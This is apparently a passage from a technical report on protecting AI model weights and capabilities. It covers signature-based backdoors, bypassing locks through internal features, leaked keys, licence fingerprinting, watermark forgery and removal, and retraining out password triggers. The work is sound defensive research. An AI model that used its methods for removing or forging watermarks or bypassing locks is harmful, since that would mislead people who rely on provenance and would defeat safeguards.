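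The third game's requirement may be too strict. A useful release has to give the same answers as the original model, so an attacker who holds both candidates could run them on a few prompts and see which one agrees with the released file. Yang and colleagues limit the attacker's computing in this game. For a release to meet the requirement, that limit would have to prevent such a comparison, or the two originals would have to give the same answers.

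All three games concern ownership, so a lock on a dangerous ability needs a different one. An attacker who recovered none of the original weights could still train the released model to do what the owner had locked. A suitable game would make the head start H a pass-or-fail test, in which the lock is secure if no attacker with a fixed budget for data and computing gets any head start from the released model.

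### A model that stores no key

The weights of a trained password lock may contain enough information about the password for someone to reproduce it. Cryptographic methods have long been able to check a credential without storing anything that could produce a valid one.

In a digital signature scheme, the owner generates two linked keys, a private one for signing messages and a public one for verifying signatures. Anyone with the verification key can check that a signature belongs to a message, but can't use the key to make a signature. RSA, a widely used scheme, works with remainders. In a toy version, the verification key is the pair (33, 3) and the signing key is 7. To sign the message 4, the owner calculates 4⁷ and takes the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check this signature by calculating 16³ and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is the original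 message, 4. With numbers this small, it is easy to work out the signing key from the verification key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and no practical method of doing this for them is publicly known.

Goldwasser and co-authors proposed building a backdoor this way in 2022. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements the design for image classifiers. The model file contains the ordinary classifier and a separate small circuit that holds the verification key. The circuit reads a message and a signature hidden in the pixels of each picture. If the signature is valid, the circuit changes the classifier's output; otherwise it leaves the output unchanged.

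Nobody can extract the signing key from this file, because it isn't there. Watching the backdoor in use doesn't help much either. Ngo and colleagues prove that an attacker who has seen many valid inputs still can't make a new one, assuming the signature scheme is sound. The attacker can still repeat an input exactly, so if the owner always signs the same fixed message, the signed message is as easy to copy as a password. If the signature covers the whole question, a copied input only lets the attacker ask that question again.

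The researchers apply the same mechanism to defensive uses, including user authentication. A person without the right signing key gets outputs from the verification circuit instead of the classifier's real predictions. Unlike a trained prompt key, this one has no near misses and leaves no memorised examples for a scanner to find.

Some related backdoors are hard even to detect. Khilar describes a proof by Goldwasser and co-authors that, for certain simple networks, no efficient method can tell from the weights whether a backdoor is present, as long as some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Later researchers extended this kind of result to other networks. These proofs assume that someone constructs the weights deliberately. But for backdoors that come from ordinary training on examples, Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if training can install a rule for recognising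 the trigger, the rule is learnable, so someone with the weights can reconstruct it.

If Kaneko is right, making a trained password longer or stranger won't stop an attacker from recovering it, and the owner has to build the check by hand. The owner can do this, unlike someone who can only add bad examples to somebody else's training data. The lock also doesn't need to be undetectable, because under Kerckhoffs's principle the attacker already knows it exists and only the signing key has to stay secret.

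### Going around the check

Suppose an owner publishes a model that requires a signature no one can forge. An attacker who runs the file on their own computer can still get the real prediction without a signature. In the authentication design, the classifier computes that prediction whether or not the signature is valid, and a selector then decides which output to pass on. The attacker can read the classifier's output and ignore the selector. Ngo and colleagues claim security for their protocols only against people who can send queries and see the results, so the claim doesn't cover anyone who has the weights.

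Blending the check into the network would make it harder to remove, but its result would still have to reach the part of the network that holds the ability. The result travels there as a pattern of internal numbers, and an attacker who finds that pattern can write it in without the key.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) demonstrates this on trained triggers. The researchers studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into many separate features. Turning up some features made a model switch languages without the trigger, and removing some suppressed the switch even when the trigger was present. The features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not always control the switch. The researchers knew the trigger and could compare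 prompts with and without it, which a thief couldn't do. But a thief who has one good answer to a locked question can use fine-tuning to find the necessary change.

A signature is a poor way to lock a capability because it only proves that somebody holds a key, and the model could work without it. The encrypted adapter described earlier has no check to skip, because it is unusable until the decryption key turns it back into weights. The swaps in a tiered model fall between the two. The file contains no authorisation check, and the public arrangement computes something different from the private one, but every value the private model needs can be read from the file.

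The signature check is still useful on a server that the owner controls, where outsiders can't remove it. If a service uses an ordinary prompt key, a contractor who reads its request logs learns the key. If users sign each question instead, the contractor finds only signatures for questions that somebody has already asked.

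## Key holders who leak or share the key

People who work in security often say that secrets inevitably leak. Whether that is true of a model's key depends mostly on how many people hold it and for how long. Suppose each of N holders has a probability p of leaking the key in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in T years is then

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{NT}$$

With p at 1 per cent, this gives:

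| Holders | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 50 | 39% | 63% | 92% |
| 200 | 87% | 98% | over 99.99% |

A leak isn't inevitable when one careful person holds the key, but with 200 equally careful holders it becomes more likely than not after about four months. To bring the one-year risk for 200 people down to 5 per cent, each person's chance of leaking the key that year would have to be about 1 in 3,900. Reducing the number of holders is easier, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting model weights and restricting access to authorised staff.

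Real leaks are not independent. If all 200 holders store the key in the same password manager, and it can leak only through a break-in there, every copy leaks at once and the risk within a year is 1 per cent instead of 87 per cent. Uncertainty about p also lowers the risk, but by less. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent for every holder, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a leak within a year is 58 per cent.

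Differences between holders raise the risk of a leak. If 198 of 200 holders would never leak the key and the other two certainly will, the average chance per holder is again 1 per cent, but a leak is certain. Someone trying to buy the key will look for people like those two.

### How secrets get out

Model locks are still mostly research designs, so the best evidence about leaked keys comes from leaks of similar secrets. Many of these secrets are API keys, strings that let software use a model on a company's servers and identify the account to bill.

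Thieves already steal AI API keys on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes how criminals make money from stolen model access. David's summary of the findings, *LLMjacking* (2026), reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and that charges for some reached $1 million before the access ended. One resale service, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Pogorelec's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that stolen keys also power an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

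An infected computer is enough for this kind of theft. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) describes the identity company Okta's study of stolen data posted on Telegram. The data came from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and included several dozen API keys and thousands of login tokens that still worked. A thief with a valid session token can take over a session without a password or a second login check. Similar malware could copy a prompt key from an application's settings or a weight key from a folder.

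Carelessness exposes far more secrets. Programmers often write a secret directly into a program and then publish the program on GitHub, a site for sharing code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) during 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. That is about one for every 68 commits. Of these secrets, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81 per cent. Commits made with the coding assistant Claude Code leaked secrets about twice as often as the average, according to daily.dev's *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks* (2026). People would presumably take more care with the key to a dangerous capability than with an ordinary API key. Even so, given these figures, 1 per cent a year doesn't seem a pessimistic guess.

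The best-known deliberate disclosure of a model began in February 2023, when Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent legal notices to get some copies removed, but people went on sharing others. The leaked files were weights rather than a key, but Meta, like the owner of a key, had depended on every recipient keeping a file private. People shared the collection even though it took up more than 200 gigabytes. The key to a tiered model with 100 billion parameters would be nearly a million times smaller.

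Some people with legitimate access sell it. For *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, Lenhard (2026) contacted brokers who buy unused AI credits from startups and resell them. One message to a startup founder offered access to OpenAI and Claude models at 40 to 50 per cent below the list price. A broker told Lenhard that their account could spend $100,000 a day. The broker supplied an address for sending requests instead of an API key, and billed for the use afterwards.

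A key holder could unlock a copy of the model and sell only its answers. The owner could not detect this by searching forums for the key.

Buyers are easy to find. In *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Feldman and two co-authors describe a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, whose makers don't allow their use in China. The resellers pass each customer's request through accounts registered abroad. Other buyers want to break into computers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency thinks attacks have become cheaper largely because hacking software is widely available alongside "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

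### Personal keys and personal copies

A leaked key can identify the leaker only if it differs from everyone else's. Telling 200 holders apart takes at least eight bits that vary between keys, because seven allow only 128 combinations. A password or list of swaps that all holders share has no such bits. Encrypting the same list separately for each laboratory doesn't help, because they all end up with identical decrypted lists, and a leaker would post the decrypted version.

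An owner could train one public model to accept 200 different passwords, give each key holder a different one, and keep a record of who received which. A leaked password would then point to the person who received it. But a leaker might find and publish a similar phrase that also works, as "Bright" did in place of "Vivid". They could also remove the lock by fine-tuning and share the unlocked model, with no password to trace.

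Ngo and colleagues give each user a personal copy of an image classifier instead, with its own secret key and a circuit that checks digital signatures. To trace a copy, the owner uses a set of test pictures whose correct answers are different for each user. For user i and a picture encoded as the message m, the label is

$$\ell_i(m) = \mathrm{HASH}(sk_i, m) \bmod c$$

where sk_i is the user's secret key, c is the number of categories, and the hash function turns its inputs into a large number that looks random. If the hash of a picture is 5,207 with one user's key and 9,314 with another's, then with ten categories their labels are 7 and 4. Each copy gives its own user's labels when it receives a valid signature made with that user's key.

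The researchers simulated 100 users and tested each copy on 100 pictures of handwritten digits. Every copy matched its own user's labels perfectly. It matched other users' labels about 10 per cent of the time with ten categories and 0.1 per cent with a thousand, the rates expected from guessing. The highest match with another user's labels was 23 per cent.

This is convincing as long as the circuit is still there, but someone with the file can remove it, just as they could skip a signature check that guards a capability. The owner also needs every user's secret to calculate the labels, so an accused user could reply that the copy leaked from the owner's office.

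In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) put the identifying marks into the model's weights. OML, which stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", is meant to let owners distribute models while still charging for their use. The owner fine-tunes the model to give a particular response to each of many secret questions. Each question and its response together form a fingerprint.

A company that wants to run the model signs a licence and puts down collateral. It must then get a signed permission from a central platform for every question its customers ask. Checkers pose as customers and occasionally ask a secret question that the model should answer with a secret response. If the service gives that response and the platform has no record of a permission for the question, the company loses its collateral. Each pair of secret question and response, called a fingerprint, works only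 once, because a check reveals it to the company.

If the company fails to report a fraction α of its questions, then n checks catch it with probability

$$P_{\text{caught}} = 1 - (1 - \alpha)^n$$

This has the same form as the formula for leaks, but here the small chances add up in the owner's favour. A company that hid 1.4 per cent of its questions would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 1,024 checks.

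The formula assumes that the fingerprints still work after the company has set up its service. Companies often add standing instructions to customers' questions, and in one version of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, this reduced the share of correct secret responses to 47 per cent. Including sample instructions in the fingerprint training raised it to 98 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned fingerprinted models on a standard collection of 50,000 instructions:

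| Fingerprints added | Fingerprints left after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 64 | 63 |
| 256 | 254 |
| 1,024 | 712 |
| 2,048 | 962 |
| 4,096 | 1,049 |
| 8,192 | 1,171 |

A few hundred surviving fingerprints are more than enough to identify a copy. But this was ordinary fine-tuning, the kind a company might do to improve its product, and someone trying to erase the fingerprints might remove more of them.

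The owner could trace leaks by putting different fingerprints in each licensee's copy, so that each copy gives its own responses to a set of secret questions. If a copy appeared online, the owner could enter those questions and identify the licensee from the responses. The same test would work on a service that sold answers without revealing which model produced them. However, the owner would have to distribute 200 different files, so the method wouldn't work with a single public file.

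### When users compare copies

Two licensees whose copies have different fingerprints can defeat the simple version of this scheme by running both copies and answering a customer only when the copies agree. A secret question produces its special response from only one copy, so the customer gets no answer. Three or more licensees can instead give the most common answer. Both tactics multiply the cost of running the service, but neither requires the licensees to know the secret questions.

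Cheng and colleagues respond by putting each fingerprint in many copies. To catch as many as K conspirators, the owner divides all the copies into K + 1 groups. For each group, the owner creates a fingerprint and puts it in every copy outside that group. K people can belong to at most K groups, so at least one group contains no conspirator. The fingerprint missing from that group is in all the conspirators' copies, so those copies all give the same secret response. When the owner sees that response, they can clear everyone in the group without the fingerprint.

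Suppose there are nine laboratories, A to I, and that B and F are conspiring.

| Round | Groups | Fingerprint that gets a response | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC, DEF, GHI | The one missing from GHI | G, H, I |
| 2 | AB, CD, EF | The one missing from CD | C, D |
| 3 | AE, B, F | The one missing from AE | A, E |

Only B and F remain. If the owner could add fingerprints during the investigation, finding two conspirators among 1,000 users would take about 60 questions. In practice the fingerprints must be in place before anyone receives a copy, when the owner doesn't yet know whom each round will clear. Cheng and colleagues therefore choose the groups at random and use more of them. For N copies and a failure probability of δ, the number of fingerprints grows in proportion to

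$$(K^2 \log N + K^4 \log K)\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The number of fingerprints needed depends heavily on the number of conspirators and very little on the number of users. With 1,000 copies and ten conspirators, the bracketed part of the formula comes to about 24,000. The formula omits a constant factor, so this isn't an exact requirement, but it is far above the roughly 1,000 fingerprints that the Mistral model could hold with little loss of accuracy. The method looks practical against two or three conspirators but doubtful against ten. The proof also covers only conspirators who require unanimous answers or take a majority vote.

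### What an owner can do with a name

An owner who can identify the leaker can sue them, report them to the police or keep their collateral. Feldman and co-authors argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers. The prospect of getting caught may also prevent some leaks. If it reduced each holder's yearly risk of leaking the key from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one leak a year among 200 holders would fall from 87 to 33 per cent.

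Deterrence works best when only money is at stake. A company that could save $100,000 by cheating has little reason to try if it has a 90 per cent chance of losing $200,000 in collateral. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because the penalty comes after the violation, and they accept it for collecting fees. But no collateral would make up for a serious misuse of virology, and they say that preventing harmful outputs requires a check before the model answers.

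Tracing also identifies the holder whose key or copy leaked, but that holder may not be the culprit. The owners of the 5,871 infected computers were victims, and threatening them with prosecution would not have removed the malware. People who later download a leaked model never signed the licence, and finding the source of the leak doesn't take the model away from them. He et al. tie permissions to customer accounts to avoid using passwords that users can share, although thieves steal access to accounts too.

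### Splitting a key

An owner can protect the stored key by dividing it among several people so that no one of them has it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method in 1979. To let any two people recover a secret number s, the owner picks a random number a and gives person x the value

$$f(x) = s + a x \pmod{q}$$

where q is a prime number and the notation means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Take s = 7, a = 3 and q = 11. Person 1 receives 10, person 2 receives 2 (the remainder of 13), and person 3 receives 5 (the remainder of 16). Any two values determine the line and therefore s, the value at x = 0. One value alone reveals nothing, because for every possible secret there is exactly one line through that point. Using a curve with more terms raises the number of people needed.

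A key can be split into shares held by five people so that any three of them can recover it. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking their share in a year, the chance that at least three leak is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 if one person held the whole key. The key can still be recovered if two people lose their shares.

But a model can't use a third of a password or a list with most of its swaps missing. Someone has to combine the shares, and the complete key then exists on the computer that loads the model. If 200 hospitals run their own unlocked copies, the complete key exists on 200 computers, even if the owner's head office splits its own key. Splitting the key at each hospital would stop one administrator from taking the stored shares, but not from copying the key or the unlocked weights once the model is running.

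Cryptographers can produce a digital signature from separate shares of a signing key without assembling the key. That would suit a service that checks signatures on its own servers. Protecting the model itself in a similar way would require computing with weights that stay encrypted. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the general method often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as ordinary calculation, which rules it out for large language models.

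## Leaked watermark keys

A watermark key usually belongs to one company, so it is less exposed than a key that 200 laboratories share. But the company needs the key wherever it generates marked text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from Claude carries the watermark even when customers reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Presumably, then, the key or something derived from it has to be used in several companies' data centres.

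### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed what is still the most widely studied text watermark. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The watermark adds three steps before the draw:

1. A program combines the secret key with the previous token to produce a number, and starts a random number generator from it.
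2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and the same previous token always give the same division.
3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.

Setting δ to 2 multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by about 7.4. If two words suit a sentence equally well and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88 per cent of the time. If one word is nearly certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", adding δ changes almost nothing, so computer code and recited facts carry only a faint mark.

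The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to recreate the lists at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where T is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 tokens. A person writing without the key would use about 100 green tokens by chance. If the detector counts 140, z is 40 divided by the square root of 50, or about 5.7, which luck alone would produce about once in 100 million texts. With a threshold of z = 4, the detector wrongly flags about 0.003 per cent of unmarked texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' own marked texts of this length averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of them.

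Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now all watermark their models' text. Google's method, SynthID-Text, changes how the model picks from its token probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to score each candidate token, then picks one through a knockout tournament that favours higher scores. The detector checks whether the chosen tokens score higher than they would by chance. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of the same method.

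### What a thief can do with the key

A thief with the key can test any text for the mark and can remove the mark by swapping green words for red ones. Each word changes the list for the next, so a well-chosen swap can turn two tokens red at once, and between 20 and 40 swaps would bring the text with 140 green tokens back to 100. An editor without the key would have to change about 100 words, or every second one, to get the same result.

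A thief can reverse this process to forge a watermark. Replacing 29 red tokens with green ones would push an ordinary 200-token text past the detection threshold. The thief can also use the stolen key to watermark text as any open-weight model generates it. Detection doesn't use the model, so it can't distinguish this text from the company's own.

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much such knowledge helps attackers by giving them every token's watermark score, which a thief could calculate from the key. They tested Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme and Gumbel-max, which, like SynthID, uses the key only to pick among tokens.

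| Attack | Success without the scores | Success with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by paraphrasing, green-list mark | 90% | 100% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words, Gumbel-max mark | 1.5% | 72% |
| Forgery by paraphrasing human text, green-list mark | 0.4% | 79% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words in human text, Gumbel-max mark | 0.2% | 56% |

Paraphrasing already removes most watermarks, so the key mainly helps people who want to remove one while changing very little of the text. It helps much more with forgery, which almost never succeeded without it. The 79 per cent success rate with the key is probably too low for a real thief, who could favour green tokens more strongly and check each attempt before publishing it.

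Forging a watermark may also do more harm than removing one. A missing watermark proves little, since the writer may have used another model or reworded the text. Detecting one is stronger evidence of the text's source, but forgery makes that evidence unreliable. In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) consider forgery more damaging because it creates false evidence against a company or a person. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who uses an open model to write text that promotes violence, then adds a company's watermark to frame the company.

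The company might search its records for the text, if it keeps them, but its watermark would be evidence against it. Once a leak is known, a company whose model really did write something harmful could also blame a forger. For a school looking for essays written by AI, watermark removal is a bigger threat than forgery, though students can already try to remove the watermark by paraphrasing, which requires no key.

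Someone can forge a watermarked passage without the key by taking genuine marked text and changing a name or inserting the word "not", which leaves nearly all the green tokens in place. So even if the key never leaks, a detected mark doesn't show that the model wrote every word.

### Learning the rule from outputs

An attacker may be able to work out part of the marking rule without stealing the key. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev used a model's answers to approximate the secret rule. They then used this approximation to guide another model in adding the mark to new text or removing it from existing text.

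How well this works depends on how many preceding tokens determine each list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and one preceding token, there are 50,000 lists, and those that follow common words come up often. With four preceding tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 possible contexts, and most never recur. But a longer context also makes the mark easier to remove, because changing one word changes the lists for several words after it.

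Carmona and colleagues compared how well watermarks resist both kinds of attack. Their forgers knew each watermark's design but not its key, and learned from 200 to 12,000 marked texts. The results below are for a small model, OPT-1.3B. The last column gives the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that the most damaging edit destroyed.

| What determines the mark | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost |
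|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the key (one fixed green list) | 100% | 15% |
| The previous token | 94% | 37% |
| Several previous tokens, green list | 5% | 93% |
| Several previous tokens, SynthID | 6% | 66% |
| The grammar of the previous sentence (their own design, KeyedLex) | 33% | 53% |

Every detector was set to accept 5 per cent of unmarked text, so forgers whose text passed 5 or 6 per cent of the time had learned practically nothing. On a larger model, SynthID accepted 9 per cent of forgeries. KeyedLex is a compromise, and the third of forgeries it accepted is still a lot for anyone who wants to use the mark as evidence.

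Milis and colleagues also found that attackers who learned from outputs could forge most texts when the mark depended on the two preceding tokens, but at most 3 per cent when it depended on three.

In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that detectors accepted 98 to 100 per cent of the texts from one of the best methods for forging green-list marks. The figure fell to between 47 and 64 per cent when the texts also had to pass an automatic quality check. The method works only if the service reveals token probabilities, which a company can refuse to do. Li and colleagues also found that, when quality counted, attacks that used a stolen rule to remove marks often did worse than asking a language model to rewrite the text.

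The evidence on whether SynthID can be forged is mixed. *DITTO* (2025) reports effective forgery by training another model on watermarked text. Carmona and colleagues tried the same approach with 10,000 marked texts, and the detector accepted at most 9 per cent of the results. Different settings might explain the disagreement. Carmona and colleagues tested SynthID as Google released it, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed the settings of its own version.

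Outsiders have trouble even confirming that Claude has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran ten versions of a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, and none detected a watermark. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the audit was inconclusive because the model had refused 44 per cent of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions, and an unwatermarked open model showed an equally large shift. This one family of tests doesn't prove that nobody could learn the watermark's rule. Still, for designs like SynthID, stealing the key currently looks like a more reliable way to forge a watermark than trying to learn the rule.

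### A detector that anyone can use

With a green-list watermark or SynthID, anyone who can read the mark can also write it, so publishing the key for transparency would do the same damage as a leak. Companies therefore keep detection on their own servers. Anthropic offers it in a private preview to regulators, fact-checkers and some other organisations.

A detector helps an attacker more when its answers are more detailed. In Milis and colleagues' tests, the forgery rate stayed at about 1 per cent or less when attackers had access to a detector that only answered yes or no. A detector that reports an exact probability is nearly as useful as one that reveals every token's score to an attacker, who can change a word, see how the probability moves and estimate the word's score from the difference.

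Public-key watermarks use one key to write the mark and another to read it. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023), the model writes an opening passage as usual, and the company signs it with a secret key. A program then hides the signature in the text that follows. To hide each bit, it has the model write a short run of tokens, reduces the run to a 0 or a 1 with a fixed public rule, and makes the model try again if the result doesn't match the bit. Anyone can recover the bits and check the signature with the published key. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes this "public verifiability" from public detection, in which anyone can run the test but may also learn how to produce text that passes it.

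Signature watermarks are easier to break by editing than green-list watermarks. Suppose a signature has 400 bits and each bit takes four tokens, for a total of 1,600. If an editor changes 16 tokens in different places, each change has an even chance of flipping a bit. Without error correction, the signature would survive about once in 65,000 cases. The same edits would lower the z-score of a typical green-list text, with 70 per cent green tokens, only from 16 to about 15.7. Fairoze and colleagues use error correction to get past stretches where the model has little choice of words, but Milis and colleagues point out that detection still needs an unbroken span of the text to survive. The signing key can also leak, and anyone who steals it can forge valid signatures.

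*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, finds that marking methods in general face the same conflict between surviving heavy editing and resisting forgery.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise with two keys. At each token, the generator randomly uses one key or the other. The company publishes one key and keeps the other private. Genuine text scores about equally well on both, whereas a forger who knows only the public key raises only the public score. The company can therefore test for an imbalance:

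$$T = S_{\text{pub}} - S_{\text{priv}}$$

A large positive T suggests forgery, and a large negative T suggests that someone has been removing the mark. Forgers who knew about this test and held back to avoid it still fooled the public detector almost every time, but at most about 45 per cent of their texts also passed the company's private tests. This protects the company better than a fully exposed key does, but much less than having no public detector, when forgery hardly ever worked.

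### Changing the key

A company can start using a new watermark key at any time, because it controls the servers that generate the text. But older text still carries the old mark, which the detector can recognise only with the old key. After 99 changes, the detector has to test each text against 100 keys, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. At a threshold of z = 4, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.003 per cent with one key and about 0.3 per cent with 100. To return to the original rate, the company has to raise the threshold to about 5, so it needs longer texts to detect the mark. The last column below assumes that 70 per cent of the tokens in marked text are green.

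| Keys to test | False alarms at z = 4 | Threshold that keeps false alarms at 0.003% | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 4.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 4.5 | 127 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 5.0 | 155 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 5.8 | 211 |

With ten thousand keys, a company could use a new one every day for 27 years, and the detector would need only about twice as much text. Changing keys often also gives a forger fewer outputs to learn from under each key, though Aremu and colleagues note that nobody knows how many outputs a company can safely release before changing keys.

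Rotation works less well after a leak because a watermark contains no date. Someone who steals the March key in June can write a text in July and pass it off as one from March. The company must then either stop accepting the March key, and lose the ability to recognise everything it marked that month, or keep accepting the key and accept the forgeries too. Independent evidence of a text's age can help. If the company knows the key was stolen in June, it can tell that a newspaper article printed in April wasn't forged with the stolen key.

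Aremu and colleagues use several keys and choose one at random for each answer. An attacker who learns from a mixture of answers tends to reproduce traces of several keys, so the detector accepts a text only if exactly one key matches. With four keys, the success rate for forging harmful text fell from as high as 87 per cent to as low as 1 per cent.

Their mathematical guarantee is weaker. If a forgery triggers each of r keys independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one matches is

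$$P_{\text{one}} = r\,p\,(1-p)^{r-1}$$

The forger's chance of success is highest when p is 1/r. With four keys, that chance is 42 per cent, and it never falls below about 37 per cent, however many keys the company adds. The defence also doesn't protect against a leak, because a thief with one of the four keys can mark a text with that key alone, and the detector will find exactly one match.

### Text from open weights

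All of these watermarks depend on a step outside the weights, between calculating the probabilities and choosing a token. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls that step and can leave it out, without finding the key or paraphrasing the output. If the developer supplied the marking program along with the weights, the download would have to include the key, and every user could forge the mark.

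Puccetti therefore suggests building the watermark into the model. One way is to train the model on watermarked text until it favours the green tokens on its own. The user can then run the weights with ordinary software and still produce watermarked text.

Such marks generally survive small changes to the model, such as storing the weights with less precision. Fine-tuning weakens them more. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested several on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. With false alarms set at 1 per cent, the detector recognised 43 per cent of texts carrying the most durable mark after 300 steps of training on mathematics, and 17 per cent after 1,500 steps. For the other methods, the figures were at most 22 and 8 per cent.

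Fine-tuning can also remove the mark from the text people want from the model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that a model fine-tuned on mathematics largely lost its mark in answers to mathematics questions, even when general text still carried it. People usually fine-tune a model for the work they want it to do, so tests on general text make these marks look more durable than they are. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes the same problem in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

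A watermark trained into a model's weights has a fixed key. If that key leaks, the developer can put a new one in the next release, but copies people have already downloaded will keep producing the old watermark.

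## Revoking and replacing a key after the weights are out

Keys that unlock capabilities raise the same problem, and whether the owner can shut out a thief depends mostly on who runs the model.

### On the owner's servers

If the weights never leave the owner's servers, the owner can cancel a credential by deleting it from a list, and the next request that uses it fails. The owner can also replace the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its update to GPT-4o.

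Some research designs make a key easy to replace by keeping it separate from the model. In Shaaban and Elmahallawy's scheme, a small network reads a special key token and selects an adapter. A program uses the key to calculate the numbers that represent the token, and training never changes those numbers. To replace a key, the operator calculates new numbers and updates the small network, without changing the base model or the adapters. *SecureGate* (2026) describes key replacement in nearly the same way. Both schemes need the operator to control the small network and the adapter files.

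Keeping the model's key out of users' hands is better still. In one version of Khan's lock, the service itself labels each request as having general, code or mathematics access. A user can then leak only an account credential, which the owner can cancel without affecting other users.

### Training out an old password

A password trained into the weights is harder to cancel, even on the owner's own servers. A filter that rejects prompts containing the leaked password can miss variants that also work. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports tests of such a filter on models with dangerous behaviour locked behind a password. Capitalising the password, adding brackets and even using some wrong passwords still unlocked the behaviour, raising its score by 0.14 to 0.55 above the base model's. A rise of 0.10 was enough to count the correct password as working. Correcting unusual spellings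 before filtering didn't help much. Near-spellings still unlocked a Qwen model, and almost any variant unlocked a Gemma model.

The owner can instead retrain the model to ignore the password. A password lock is a kind of backdoor, so the best available measurements come from research on removing backdoors. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) put six backdoors into separate copies of two four-billion-parameter models and compared ways of removing them. The table gives the share of prompts on which the old trigger still worked, averaged over the six backdoors.

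| Removal method | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Training on ordinary examples | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Training on ordinary examples with the old trigger inserted | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Editing the weights directly | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Ordinary training often leaves an old trigger working, so an owner can't expect routine updates to disable a leaked password. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that backdoors survive further fine-tuning when the trainer doesn't know the trigger. The owner knows the password but may not know every similar string that also works.

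The averages of about 29 per cent combine very different results. After training with the trigger inserted, the trigger worked on at most 1 per cent of prompts for four of the six backdoors. It still worked on 84 to 91.5 per cent for the other two, which made the model insert a secret string into computer code. The training examples came from a general collection of instructions, so they probably gave the model too little practice at ignoring the trigger in coding requests. An owner who wants to retire a password for virology should therefore train the model to ignore it in virology questions, and test the result on other virology questions.

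The direct edit starts from the average internal numbers that the model produces with the trigger and without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction b, scaled to length one. The simplest version of the edit changes each weight table W that writes to those internal numbers:

$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top}W, \qquad b^{\top}W' = b^{\top}W - (b^{\top}b)\,b^{\top}W = 0$$

The edited table can no longer add anything in the direction b. For example, if there were two internal numbers and b pointed along the first, the edit would set the first row of W to zero.

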